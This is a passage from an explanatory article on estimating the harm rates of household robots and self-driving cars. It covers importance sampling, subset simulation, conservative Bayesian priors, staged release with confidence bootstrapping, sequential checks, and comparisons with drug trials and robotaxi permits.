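Suppose the assessor is so sure about the stove that 99% of the 20,000 runs have a child near it. Each failure in any other scene now has a weight of 99. Suppose also that the robot harms someone in 1 of every 10,000 other scenes, and the assessor doesn't know this. These failures double the robot's true rate of harm to about 1 in 5,000.

Only 200 runs cover those other scenes, so there is a 98% chance that none of them ends in harm. The assessor then reports a rate of about 1 in 10,000, half the true rate, with an apparent error of 7%. In the other 2% of tests, a single failure in those scenes counts as much as 9,801 failures near the stove and raises the estimate to about 1 in 200. Almost every individual test is therefore badly wrong, even though the average over many such tests is correct.

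The usual remedy is to keep a share of ordinary scenes in the mix. Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, show that if a share α of the runs comes from the dangerous scenes and the rest from ordinary use, no weight can exceed

1 / (1 − α)

Importance sampling measures known dangers faster but takes longer to reveal hazards that the risk score misses. If 10% of runs are ordinary, the largest possible weight is 10, and a hazard that the score misses completely appears in the test at a tenth of its natural frequency. By the zero-failure rule, ruling out an overlooked harm with a rate of 1 in 10,000 would then take 300,000 runs, compared with 30,000 under plain sampling.

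Methods that adjust which cases they sample as they go can also keep sampling around the first failures they find and miss others. *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* (2025) includes a test problem with three separate failure regions. One is easy to overlook, and missing it biases the estimate. To reduce this risk, the paper uses a heavy-tailed distribution, which puts more samples far from the known failures.

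An upper bound has to allow for heavily weighted failures that haven't happened yet. At 95% confidence, the bound that Dietrich and colleagues derive is approximately

estimate + √(7.4·V / n) + 8.6·W / n

where V is the variance of the weighted results and W is the largest possible weight. For the original stove test, with half the runs near the stove, this gives about 1 in 1,000, ten times the estimated rate. Plain sampling would be expected to produce two harmful failures in 20,000 runs, and an exact count would then support 1 in 3,200. The weighted test gives a much better estimate but a weaker guarantee, and its bound becomes the tighter one only after about 1.5 million runs. The advantage can come sooner in other problems. In a simulated car-braking problem, Dietrich and colleagues found that their bound tightened faster than the one from plain counting.

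Long tasks make the weights more uneven, because the weight of a run is the product of the weights at each step. A common measure of the damage is the effective sample size,

(Σw)² / Σw²

which is the number of equally weighted runs that would be worth as much. If the weights at each step average 1 and their squares average 1.1, 30 independent steps divide the effective sample size by 17, and 100 steps divide it by about 14,000. Liu and Feng (2024), in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, warn that importance sampling can become severely inefficient in complex traffic for this kind of reason.

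He and colleagues also tried weighted testing on a real robot arm that had to put a banana on a plate. They used a risk score trained on 99 attempts and ran 50 trials, with an effective sample size of 12.4. The original policy's estimated failure rate was 11.2% (95% interval 6.2% to 16.7%). With the specialist, it was 3.7% (1.3% to 6.6%).

Fifty unweighted trials with a failure rate of 11.2% would give an interval about 17 points wide, so the weighting seems to have helped. But the researchers calculated their intervals by resampling the recorded trials, which can't account for a heavily weighted failure that never occurred. If the test kept the same 10% share of ordinary scenes as the data collection, one such failure could add up to 20 points to the estimate. Weighted testing on a real robot also causes more collisions and dropped objects, so the team kept people away.

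### Splitting a rare failure into likelier steps

Subset simulation, also known as multilevel splitting, breaks a rare failure into a chain of more common events. If a run must pass through levels L₁, L₂ and so on to reach a failure at level Lₖ, then

P(failure) = P(L₁) × P(L₂ | L₁) × … × P(Lₖ | Lₖ₋₁)

Suppose the failure is a robot's arm hitting a person, and each level is a closer approach to the person. The assessor simulates 1,000 ordinary scenes and keeps the 100 in which the arm came closest. The assessor then makes small random changes to those 100 to produce 1,000 new scenes in which the arm always comes at least that close, and again keeps the closest 100. If contact is the sixth level and a tenth of the scenes reach each new level, the probability of contact is 1 in a million.

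This takes about 6,000 runs. If the runs were independent, the relative error would be about 23%. Plain sampling would need 18.5 million runs to match that. The real error is larger because the altered scenes resemble the ones they came from. The method also needs a model of how likely each scene is, since the assessor must accept or reject each change according to the probability of the resulting scene.

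The search also needs a measure of how close a run came to failure. *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (2018) uses the shortest time to collision. For a simulated F-16 fighter pulling out of a dive, Kruse and colleagues combine the plane's altitude with its margin before a stall. They use the intermediate levels to steer importance sampling towards failures, without multiplying the probabilities. They also warn that methods based on chains of altered scenes can take many iterations to find every kind of failure. In a home, as with near misses, no single measure of closeness would cover every hazard.

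### Searches that give no rate

Adversarial search looks for failures without measuring how common they are. One version, adaptive stress testing, uses reinforcement learning to find the most likely sequence of events that ends in a failure (Kim, 2026, *ROBOGATE*). This helps developers make repairs. For example, a developer who learns that the robot drops pans with wet handles can fix the grip without knowing how often handles are wet.

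The share of runs that fail in such a search depends on where the tester looks. Kim simulated one arm with one fixed controller picking up and placing objects. The arm succeeded in 33.3% of 10,000 runs spread evenly over conditions such as friction and weight, and in 63.9% of another 10,000 concentrated where success and failure were both common. Neither figure is the success rate in a factory, because neither set of runs matches how often each condition occurs there. A search that finds no failures doesn't give a failure rate either, unless the tester knows how likely the search was to find one.

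### From driving to robots

Most of these methods came to robotics from research on automated cars. The 2018 paper argued that nobody could define "correct" driving well enough to prove that a car always does it. For example, a car might have to run a red light to escape a truck with failed brakes. The paper instead proposed estimating the probability of a dangerous event in normal traffic.

Liu and Feng call the main obstacle the curse of rarity. Dangerous events are so rare, and traffic can vary in so many ways, that most data contain almost no information about these events. The problem gets worse as a car improves, because its remaining failures are harder to find.

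In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues trained the simulated cars around a test car to make dangerous manoeuvres at the moments that would make the crash-rate estimate most precise. They discarded uneventful moments from the training data, which removed 99.3% of the time steps in one experiment. The test car crashed in about 3 of every 1,000 drives of 400 metres, compared with 1.6 in 10 million in natural traffic. After they weighted the results to correct for the added danger, the two methods' estimates agreed.

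Plain simulation needed 190 million drives, with about 30 crashes, to measure the crash rate to within 30%. The new method needed about 91,000 drives, with about 290 crashes. It needed about ten times as many crashes because its weights were uneven, but crashes were 20,000 times as common. More crashes don't always make the estimate more accurate, since another way of training the surrounding cars also made crashes more common but gave a weighted estimate that was too low.

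The same research group later used dense learning to train the car itself. According to University of Michigan Engineering's *Self-driving cars* (2026), training on near misses as well as crashes improved safety performance by 90% on a test track. The group also extended this work to walking robots and robot arms.

In a 2026 behavioural safety assessment, Liu and colleagues applied importance sampling to Autoware, an open-source driving system. From about 3,500 simulated laps of a test track, they estimated that Autoware would crash 3 times per 1,000 miles, about 1,000 times the human rate. They also found a fault that left the car stuck in a roundabout, and the developers then fixed it. But they gave Autoware the true positions of nearby vehicles instead of camera images, so the crash rate excludes crashes caused by perception mistakes.

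### No model of household scenes

The formulas work for any robot, but they require P(x), the probability of each scene in real use. For driving, researchers can estimate P(x) from recordings of traffic. Liu and colleagues gave each simulated driver a small chance of overlooking a nearby vehicle, then adjusted the chances of different human errors until the mix of crashes matched official records. The simulated drivers had 2.93 crashes per million miles, compared with 3.00 in Michigan. The close match is partly a result of the adjustment, so it is weaker evidence than a successful prediction, but it does tie the simulation to real traffic.

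Nobody has a comparable model of homes. In their Go2 test, He and colleagues treat every bump on the grid as equally common, which is reasonable for comparing two policies on the same ground. But the test doesn't give the failure rate in a real garden, and they note that their set of scenes need not match real use.

An error in the assumed frequency of a scene causes a proportional error in the estimated rate. The table keeps the 20,000 runs and 100 harmful failures from the original stove test and changes only how often a child is assumed to be near the stove.

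| Assumed share of tasks with a child near the stove | Weight of each failure | Estimated harm rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.002 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1% | 0.02 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 5% | 0.1 | 1 in 2,000 |

If the true share is 1% and the assessor assumes 0.1%, the estimate will be ten times too low, and a billion more runs would make it more precise without correcting the error. Such errors are easy to make when conditions are linked, as with the toddler and the dropped pan. If 10% of tasks involve cooking and a child is in the kitchen during 10% of all tasks, multiplying the two suggests that both happen together in 1% of tasks. But if a child is there for half of the cooking tasks, the true share is 5%.

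The assessor can at least correct such an error without rerunning the simulation, by recalculating the weights from the stored runs. Scene frequencies are also much quicker to measure than harm, because a scene that occurs in 1% of tasks comes up 100 times as often as a harm that occurs in 1 in 10,000. The observations should come from homes where the robot is working, because its presence can change how often a scene occurs. For example, a child may come into the kitchen to watch it.

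More accurate estimates of how often each scene occurs can't correct for scenes missing from the simulator. If no simulated child ever climbs onto the worktop, the estimated rate of harm leaves out that danger. Paired real trials can correct the simulator's errors in the scenes it contains, but they won't reveal a missing scene if the assessor draws the trials from the simulator's own list of scenes.

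## Counting evidence gathered before the trials

A maker usually knows a lot about a robot before its first trial in a real home. Engineers have run it in simulation and tested the parts that limit its speed and force, and the company may have sold similar robots before. The zero-failure rule uses none of this evidence. A carefully engineered robot and a carelessly engineered one both need about 3,000 tasks without a harmful failure to support a claim that the rate is at most 1 in 1,000.

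Bayesian inference can take the earlier evidence into account. The assessor starts with a prior, which gives a probability to every possible failure rate p, and multiplies each probability by (1 − p)^n, the chance that a robot with that rate would complete n tasks without a failure. Once rescaled to total 1, the results give the probability that this robot's failure rate is below any chosen limit.

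### How the prior can decide the answer

A prior has little effect on the result when a trial contains many failures, but its shape can determine the result when there are none. Statisticians who want a prior that carries no information often use a beta distribution with two equal parameters, Beta(a, a), but they disagree about the value of a. The table shows the results of using three values of a for the household robot's 300 tasks without an injury.

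| Value of a | Injury rate supported (95% probability) |
|---|---|
| 1 (the uniform prior) | 1 in 100 |
| 0.5 (the Jeffreys prior) | 1 in 160 |
| 0.1 | 1 in 520 |

*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) reports the same spread in a medical example. A new contrast agent for scans had caused no serious reactions in 167 patients, and the 95% bound on the risk ranged from almost zero to 1.8%, depending on a. A longer trial would not remove this dependence, because the prior influences estimates of rare events at any sample size, as *Neutral noninformative and informative conjugate beta and gamma prior distributions* (Kerman, 2011) shows.

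A prior built from real judgements can go wrong too. Winkler and colleagues used the old agent's known risk, 0.15%, as the average for the new agent's risk, and assumed a 95% chance that the new risk was below 0.75%. They fitted a beta distribution to these two judgements, and the 167 clean cases then gave a bound of 0.11%, about a sixteenth of the 1.8% from the zero-failure rule. But the fitted distribution gives a probability of about two-thirds to a risk below one in a million. Neither judgement implied that, and much of the reduction in the bound depends on it.

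### The least favourable prior

In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor needs to state only a few beliefs that they can defend. Many priors fit those beliefs, and the assessor uses a theorem to find the one that gives the lowest confidence in the claim.

The idea grew out of the licensing of the Sizewell B nuclear reactor in the early 1990s. Experts could not agree that the evidence for its shutdown software supported a rate of 1 failure in 10,000 demands, so regulators accepted 1 in 1,000 instead. Some people seem to have reasoned that if they were fairly confident in the stricter figure, they could treat the weaker one as true. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) shows when this reasoning is justified.

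Without any tests, an expert's confidence is almost never enough to support a claim of a low failure rate. To conclude that the next demand has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing, an expert would need to be 99.91% confident that the failure rate is no higher than 1 in 10,000, because the remaining doubt might concern software that always fails. A few demands without a failure rule out software that bad. An expert who is 90% confident that the rate is below 1 in 2,000 has to allow for a 10% chance of failure on the first demand, but only a 0.13% chance on the next demand after 50 without a failure.

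Zhao, Robu and colleagues adapted the method to automated cars in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019), and *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* developed it further. For a system that does not change during the test, the assessor states a prior confidence θ that the failure rate is no higher than a design goal ε. The assessor also states a lower bound on the rate, which is above zero because even a car with perfect software can burst a tyre.

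Suppose the claim is that the rate is at most p, which is weaker than the goal. After n clean trials, the least favourable prior sits on two points. It puts all of θ exactly at ε, because a system that only just meets its goal is the good system least likely to produce a clean record. It puts the remaining 1 − θ just above p, because a system that only just breaks the claim is the bad system most likely to pass. The confidence in the claim is then at least

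θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − p)^n]

Setting this equal to the required confidence C and solving for n gives

n ≈ ln[(1 − θ)·C / (θ·(1 − C))] / (p − ε)

For a robot with a goal of 1 in 10,000, a claim of 1 in 1,000, a θ of 0.9 and a C of 0.95, the fraction in brackets is 0.1 × 0.95 / (0.9 × 0.05), or 2.11. Its logarithm is 0.747, and dividing by 0.0009 gives 830 clean tasks. The zero-failure rule requires about 3,000, or 3.6 times as many. The 2020 study uses these figures for vehicles in restricted places such as farms, and gives the ratio more loosely as two to three.

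The requirement is so low because the test only has to reduce the assessor's doubt from 10% to 5%. The test is fairly weak by itself, since a robot with a failure rate just above 1 in 1,000 would pass it 44% of the time.

### Strong and weak prior confidence

For cars, the study sets a goal of one-hundredth of the human death rate and calculates how many miles without a death would show that the cars are no more deadly than human drivers. The table lists the result beside RAND's 275 million miles and includes the robot example.

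| Prior confidence θ | Miles without a death | Clean robot tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million | 5,700 |
| 50% | 273 million | 3,300 |
| 80% | 144 million | 1,700 |
| 90% | 69 million | 830 |
| 95% | none | none |
| Zero-failure rule | 275 million | 3,000 |

RAND's example fleet of 100 cars could drive 69 million miles in about three years, compared with 12.5 years for the mileage RAND calculated. An assessor with little confidence in the design needs more miles than RAND calculated, because the test results have to overcome that doubt. In the robot example, prior confidence reduces the number of trials needed only if it is above about 56%.

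### Why the goal limits the claim

The saving also shrinks as the claim approaches the goal. Here θ is still 0.9 and the goal is still 1 in 10,000.

| Claimed harm rate | Clean tasks with prior confidence | Clean tasks by the zero-failure rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 830 | 3,000 |
| 1 in 5,000 | 7,500 | 15,000 |
| 1 in 8,000 | 29,900 | 24,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | no number is enough | 30,000 |

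No number of clean tasks will support a claim stricter than the goal. The assessor has said only that the rate is probably at or below 1 in 10,000, so it could be exactly 1 in 10,000. The least favourable prior gives no probability to anything lower, and a clean record can't raise a probability of zero. Confidence that the robot meets the goal stays at 90% however many clean tasks it completes, because the bad robots in the prior are almost indistinguishable from the good ones.

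Bishop and colleagues think that most experts would find this limit too strict after a very long clean record. An assessor can get around it by stating a second belief about a lower rate, but people are poor at judging such extreme probabilities. The assessor can instead give some probability to the system having no faults at all, which removes the limit. That may be reasonable for a simple safety function that engineers have verified, but hardly for a learned policy.

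### What one failure costs

The floor has no effect on the number of tasks required until a failure occurs, but then its effect is large. In the robot example, one harmful failure raises the requirement from 830 tasks to about 28,400 if the floor is 1 in 10^15, the value the study uses for cars, and to about 7,700 if the floor is one in a million. Under the zero-failure rule, the same failure would raise the requirement only from 3,000 to 4,740.

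The increase is so large because a failure changes the least favourable prior. After a failure, a sceptic can suppose that any robot that meets the goal has a rate of harm at the floor. Such a robot would almost never cause harm, so a single harmful failure is strong evidence that the tested robot does not meet the goal. Evidence that even good robots sometimes fail, such as records of broken motors, can justify a higher floor, which makes the increase smaller.

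The number of clean tasks needed to make up for a failure also depends on how long the robot had run before it. A robot that failed once after a million clean tasks would need only about 10,000 more to restore its earlier claim. The study shows that this number approaches 1/ε as the record grows. After a million tasks, the claim is close to the goal, and a robot exactly at the goal would have failed about 100 times, so a single failure is not surprising.

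When several failures occur, the method can require far more miles than RAND's. About 43 deaths would be expected over RAND's 5 billion miles. With 43 deaths, the study requires 79 billion miles to support the same claim, and the observed death rate would then be about a sixteenth of the claimed limit.

All of this assumes that after a failure the maker blames bad luck and doesn't change the robot. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Robots Deployed in Extreme Environments* (2018) points out that makers normally redesign a robot after a catastrophic failure, so assessors mostly see records without such failures. The paper gives this as a reason to draw conservative conclusions from those records.

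### Where prior confidence could come from

One source of this evidence is a separate safety function. The 2020 study suggests starting with the fraction of similar systems, verified in a similar way, that turned out to have no safety faults, then reducing it to allow for doubts about the data. A force limit on a household robot would cover only collisions. Suppose an assessor is 95% sure that collisions cause no more than half the harm that the goal allows, and 80% sure that everything else stays within the other half. The doubts could add up to 25%, so θ would be 75% and the robot would need about 2,050 clean tasks instead of 830.

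Clean simulated runs can also raise θ, but only as far as the assessor trusts the simulator. If there is a 20% chance that the simulator leaves out an important hazard, a cautious assessor can't raise θ above 80% using simulation alone, however many runs are clean.

A third possible source of evidence is the record of similar robots. *Conservative Claims for the Probability of Perfection of a Software-based System* (Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, 2018) treats each program as a random draw from all the programs that a development process might produce, so an assessor can learn about the process from how its earlier products performed. If ten earlier policies all met the goal, the zero-failure rule supports a success rate of only about 74% for the process, at 95% confidence. Supporting 90% would take 29 policies. Showing that they met a goal of 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 clean tasks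 for each policy, and policies trained on much the same data would not be independent draws. Few makers will have a record like that, so a θ of 0.9 is hard to justify from past products alone.

Whatever the source, an assessor shouldn't count the same evidence twice. If a pilot in 50 homes helped to set θ, its clean tasks can't also count towards the 830.

### Opinion in numerical form

One objection is that θ is just an opinion expressed as a number. *Assurance 2.0* (2020), a method for building structured safety arguments, allows assessors to use their confidence that a system has no faults as an input to conservative Bayesian inference. But Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), who wrote templates for such arguments about autonomous systems, call calculating confidence "very much a research topic". *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) reports significant doubt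 among practitioners that anyone can reliably put an absolute number on confidence in a safety case, though it still uses such numbers to compare cases.

Defenders of the method can reply that every release decision depends on prior opinion, and that stating θ at least lets others challenge it. There are also established ways to obtain such figures, such as formal interviews in which experts say how surprised they would be by various failures. Assessments of nuclear risk have used similar methods. Salako and Muhammad, who cite these interviews in their 2026 study of driving software, recommend repeating the calculation with other defensible values of θ.

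The method also limits the influence of opinion, since it adds no assumptions about the shape of the prior and never supports a claim stricter than the goal, but the remaining influence is large. An assessor who raises θ from 90% to 95% removes the need for any trials. If assessors are overconfident, and designs they rate at 90% meet their goal only 60% of the time, 830 clean tasks would guarantee 76% confidence instead of 95%. A regulator could reduce this risk by capping θ at, say, 80% unless assessors can show that their past estimates were accurate.

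Winkler and colleagues object to conservatism itself and would rather assessors were candid about everything they believe. One of them had a newborn daughter who tested positive for a rare disorder, after about 13,000 babies had correctly tested negative. The zero-failure rule's cautious upper bound on the false-positive rate implied a less than 2% chance that she had the disorder. A prior based on expert advice implied about 5%, so the cautious bound would have understated her chance of being ill.

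Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, accept part of this point. A prior is conservative only for a particular claim, set of data and statistical model, and the least favourable prior is not what the assessor believes. An assessor who wants to know the chance of a year without harm therefore has to find the least favourable prior for that question, which may differ from the one for a limit on the harm rate. The method is better suited to a yes-or-no decision about release than to estimating the expected number of injuries.

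### Logs that omit the kind of failure

Even the correct least favourable prior can give an optimistic answer if the log doesn't separate a safety monitor's false alarms from its missed dangers, as in the 2026 study by Salako and Muhammad. The missing detail can make an enormous difference after one failure, though it has no effect if there have been none.

Suppose the log records a missed danger, and the assessor has set a floor only for missed dangers and false alarms combined. A sceptic can assume that a good monitor fails only through false alarms. The missed danger then rules out every good monitor, and no amount of clean operation will restore confidence. If the log recorded only "one failure", the assessor could regain confidence after a long enough clean record, and so would end up more confident with less information.

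Separate floors for each kind of failure make recovery possible but sometimes very slow. Suppose the robot with a million clean tasks can cause harm only through burns or collisions, each with a floor of one in a million. Under their theorem, if the log doesn't record which kind of failure occurred, about 10,000 further clean tasks restore the earlier claim. If the log records a burn, the robot needs about 6.2 million. A burn counts against the robot much more than an unspecified failure does because a good robot might cause almost all its harm through collisions.

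Some of this pessimism is artificial, because the sceptic chooses a prior after seeing which failure occurred. Salako and Muhammad acknowledge that nobody could choose such a prior in advance, but argue that it is consistent with the assessor's stated beliefs. Better evidence about how often good robots cause each kind of harm would leave the sceptic fewer priors to choose from.

If a log no longer shows what kind of failures occurred, they recommend calculating the confidence for every combination of kinds that fits the log and using the lowest result. For two unspecified failures, the assessor would calculate it for two burns, two collisions, and one of each. A maker can avoid the problem by recording the kind of every harmful failure from the first trial onwards.

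## Releasing robots in stages

Evidence gathered before a trial can shorten the trial, but it can't replace use in real homes. Koopman and Wagner describe a circular problem in releasing self-driving cars. Only large-scale use can resolve the remaining doubt about their safety, but that doubt is the reason not to permit large-scale use. Household robots have the same problem. The usual response is staged deployment. A maker releases the robot to a few homes, checks what happens, and only then adds more homes, tasks or people.

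### Positive trust balance

Koopman and Wagner propose releasing a self-driving car once good evidence suggests it will be safe, even if nobody can be highly confident yet. Their approach, positive trust balance, has four parts: as much testing and simulation as is feasible, rigorous engineering, monitoring after release, and a safety culture that ensures the company acts on what it learns.

They use an example to explain why testing is not enough. A developer simulates 10 billion miles, using recordings of 100 million miles of real driving, and checks the simulations with 10 million test miles. A hazard that occurs once in 100 million miles has a 37% chance of being absent from the recordings. If there were 100 such hazards, about 37 would be missing, and a car would meet one of them about every 2.7 million miles.

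Monitoring is meant to find these hazards before they kill anyone. The developer links each safety claim to events it can count, including near misses. For example, the developer of a household robot might claim that the robot never carries hot liquid within a metre of a child. Every breach would count against that claim, even if nobody got burned.

The approach fails if a company uses it as an excuse to release early. Koopman and Wagner reject setting low initial standards and relying on later updates to fix bugs, and they reject waiting for several fatal crashes before acting. A company must still follow established engineering practices, even though those for machine learning are still developing. One weakness of the approach is that it doesn't specify how much evidence is enough. Another is that outsiders can't easily measure a safety culture. Koopman has since extended his work to household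 robots and other machines that use AI in the physical world. In June, he told a conference that "everyone is struggling with the safety of these devices" (James, 2026).

### How much harm a stage can cause

A limit on the size of each stage relies less on trust. After n uses without a harmful failure, the zero-failure rule gives an upper bound of 3/n on the failure rate. If the next stage has g·n uses, the expected number of harmful failures at that bound is

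g·n × 3/n = 3g

| Size of each stage, compared with all earlier use | Harmful failures to expect at the bound | Stages needed to go from 3,000 tasks to 3 million |
|---|---|---|
| One tenth | 0.3 | 73 |
| Equal | 3 | 10 |
| Ten times | 30 | 3 |

Because n cancels out, a longer clean record permits a larger stage, but only in proportion to past use. If a maker hears about injuries quickly and stops at the first one, a stage that doubles total use would usually cause fewer than three injuries.

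### Confidence bootstrapping

The 3g figure is pessimistic because it is calculated as if the robot were as dangerous as its record allows. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, also take into account the chance that the robot has no dangerous fault. In their method, which they call confidence bootstrapping, a little confidence in the robot's safety justifies a little use, and if that use causes no harm, the increased confidence justifies more use.

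Let θ be the probability, before release, that the robot has no dangerous fault. After n clean uses, the chance that the next m are also clean is at least the minimum over x of

[θ + (1 − θ)(1 − x)^(n+m)] / [θ + (1 − θ)(1 − x)^n]

where x is the failure rate if the robot does have a fault. The formula comes from Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, who explain why the worst value of x lies between the extremes. A robot that fails almost every time would already have failed, and one that almost never fails is little threat to the next stage. After 3,000 clean tasks, with θ at 0.5 and another 3,000 planned, the worst case is a robot that harms someone about once in 3,400 tasks.

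When a stage doubles total use, the minimum chance of a clean stage simplifies to 2√θ / (1 + √θ), which is 83% when θ is 0.5. For the same θ, the minimum is 97% if total use grows by only a tenth.

The table, from Bishop and colleagues, shows the θ needed for a given chance of a clean stage.

| Next stage, compared with all earlier use | θ for a 90% chance | θ for a 95% chance | θ for a 99% chance |
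|---|---|---|---|
| One fifth | 0.26 | 0.50 | 0.86 |
| Equal | 0.67 | 0.82 | 0.96 |
| 5 times | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| 100 times | 0.89 | 0.95 | 0.99 |

A modest θ is enough for small stages, but a stage 100 times as large as all earlier use requires a θ about as high as the desired confidence, so the clean record adds almost nothing.

A growing fleet also uses up its permitted tasks faster. Suppose the record justifies k times as much use as there has been so far. A fleet of constant size could run for k times as long as it already has, but one that has grown steadily from zero could run for only √(k + 1) − 1 times as long. With k at 5, a year of clean operation justifies five more years for the constant fleet and about 17 months for the growing one. In another example, five vehicles run for two years, and then a factory starts adding ten a month. The evidence then covers only about 10 more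 months. If the factory adds only three a month for the first year, the evidence covers more than 15 months.

A learned policy probably has some dangerous faults, so Bishop and colleagues also allow θ to be the confidence that the failure rate is at most some very low value ε. The chance of a clean stage is then the earlier result multiplied by (1 − ε)^m, a factor that makes little difference when ε·m is small.

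The first uses are the riskiest because there is no record yet to correct a mistaken safety claim. A developer might be 99% confident that a system's failure rate is one in a billion, when the rate could be 1 in 1,000 if that claim is wrong. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024) calculate in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* that this supports a failure probability of only about 1 in 100,000 for the next use. Nearly all of that risk comes from the 1% doubt, so a stricter claim held with the same confidence would hardly reduce it.

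### A release plan for a household robot

The plan below applies these calculations to a hypothetical household robot. Each unsupervised stage at most doubles the relevant clean record, and θ is 0.5. "Adults" means adults who have agreed to take part.

| Step | Homes | Tasks | People present | Supervision | Earlier clean tasks that count | New tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | Tidying | Adults | Someone beside the robot with a stop button | 0 | 3,000 |
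| 2 | 200 | Tidying | Adults | The same | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| 3 | 200 | Tidying | Adults | None, with help on call | 600 | 600 |
| 4 | 2,000 | Tidying | Adults | None, with help on call | 1,200 at the start | 37,200, in five doublings |
| 5 | 20 | Tidying | Adults and children | Someone beside the robot | 0 | 3,000 |
| 6 | 20 | Cooking | Adults | Someone beside the robot | 0 | 3,000 |

Removing the supervisor is a large step because supervised tasks provide less evidence about how safely the robot works alone. If the supervisor prevents 90% of harm, the 6,000 tasks in steps 1 and 2 provide only as much evidence as 600 unsupervised ones. If a maker counted all 6,000 and allowed another 6,000 unsupervised tasks, it would multiply the relevant record by 11, from 600 tasks to 6,600, and the guaranteed chance of a clean stage would fall from 83% to about 60%.

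A clean record through the end of step 4 would support a harm rate of at most 1 in 12,800 for unsupervised tidying around adults. Each doubling has at least an 83% chance of going cleanly, but the guaranteed chance that all six doublings in steps 3 and 4 go cleanly is only about 52%, so the maker should plan for the possibility that the release stops partway.

The maker has to start gathering evidence again from zero when it adds children or cooking, because they bring new hazards. When it adds homes in a second town, the earlier evidence can still help, since the maker may have good reason to think that tidying is no more dangerous there. In an example from Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, a car has driven through 200 summer situations without failure, which gives 84% confidence in it. Adding 1,000 failure-free winter situations raises that confidence to about 90%, after which the benefit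 levels off.

The maker should also decide before release which events will stop or reverse a stage.

| Event | Response |
|---|---|
| An injury or a fire | Stop every robot that runs this policy, investigate, and return to step 1 |
| 12 near misses within 3,000 tasks | Pause the stage and look for a common cause |
| A task or person outside the current step | Stop the task and leave it out of the count |
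| Missing logs | Leave the affected tasks out of the count |
| A new version of the policy | Pause until an assessor decides how much of the record still applies |

The limit of 12 near misses assumes that the maker wants at most 1 injury in 10,000 tasks and believes that 1 near miss in 20 leads to an injury. Near misses should then occur on average at most once in 500 tasks, or six times in 3,000. A robot with exactly that rate would have 12 or more near misses in 3,000 tasks only about 2% of the time, so the limit would rarely stop an acceptable robot. If a smaller share of near misses led to injuries, the limit could be higher.

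One injury ends the bootstrapping argument because it shows that the robot has a dangerous fault. Bishop and colleagues think this rule is reasonable early on, when even one accident is a strong warning. The rule becomes too strict for a very large fleet, where an acceptably safe robot will eventually hurt someone.

The plan also needs a waiting period after each step. At three chores a day in each of 200 homes, the robots would complete the 600 tasks of step 3 in one day, possibly before anyone noticed a bruise or a damaged cable. Running the robots for longer would also expose them to more conditions.

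### Looking at the record more than once

A maker can check the record every day without weakening the zero-failure rule, as long as it stops at the first harmful failure. A robot with a failure rate of exactly p still has only a 5% chance of completing 3/p tasks without a harmful failure. But if the maker continues after a failure and keeps recalculating the ordinary 95% bound until it is low enough, the bound no longer gives 95% confidence.

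| Failures tolerated before giving up | Chance that a robot with failure rate p passes at some point |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0% |
| 1 | 7.6% |
| 2 | 9.4% |
| 3 | 10.8% |
| 4 | 11.9% |

Without a cap on failures or time, such a robot would eventually pass, because its record would fall below the limit by chance.

One remedy is an error budget, which divides the permitted 5% chance of error among the planned checks. With five checks, each could have a 1% chance of error, so the robot would need to complete 4.6/p tasks without harm to pass a check, instead of 3/p. The maker has to fix the number of checks in advance, or give each new check half the previous share, so that the total never exceeds 5%.

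A confidence sequence is a series of bounds that are valid however often anyone looks. A simple one uses the same kind of imaginary gambler that can test a robot's average score. Before release, the gambler bets that the failure rate is p/10 and not p. After n tasks with k failures, each dollar has become

0.1^k · e^(0.9·n·p)

If the true rate is p or higher, there is at most a 5% chance that this ever reaches $20. Setting the expression equal to 20 and solving for p gives an upper bound of

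(3.33 + 2.56·k) / n

The table compares the number of tasks needed to support a harm rate of at most 1 in 10,000.

| Harmful failures so far | Ordinary bound, one check | Error budget, five checks | Confidence sequence, any number of checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30,000 | 46,100 | 33,300 |
| 1 | 47,400 | 66,400 | 58,900 |
| 2 | 63,000 | 84,100 | 84,500 |

The confidence sequence suits a robot that rarely fails, since constant checking adds only 11% to the amount of failure-free operation required. After many failures, its upper bound is too high, settling at about 2.6 times the observed failure rate. It also can't correct for a poor sample or account for changes to the robot. Salako and Muhammad restrict their Bayesian results to periods between significant updates for a similar reason.

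### Drugs

New drugs have long been released in stages. A drug typically goes first to 20 to 100 volunteers, then to up to several hundred patients, and then to 300 to 3,000. Committees often check the results of large trials partway through, using error budgets like the one above. Once the drug is on sale, its maker and regulators continue to collect reports of harm.

General sale still exposes far more people to a drug than trials do. If 3,000 patients take a drug without a particular serious reaction, the reaction could still affect up to 1 in 1,000 people, or 1,000 of the first million buyers.

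User reports can also miss harm that often has other causes. Merck withdrew its painkiller Vioxx in 2004, five years after approval, when a placebo-controlled trial showed that it increased the risk of heart attacks and strokes. Many older people have these anyway, so individual reports could not easily reveal the drug's effect. Falls among elderly owners of household robots would be similarly hard to interpret. A maker could compare the rate of falls in their homes with the rate in similar homes still waiting for a robot.

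### Robotaxis

California issues separate permits for testing automated cars with a safety driver, testing them without one and offering them to the public. In August 2023, state regulators allowed Cruise, then owned by General Motors, to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. Less than two months later, another car knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise car, which hit her and then dragged her about 20 feet. The state suspended Cruise's driverless permits that month and said the company had misrepresented safety information.

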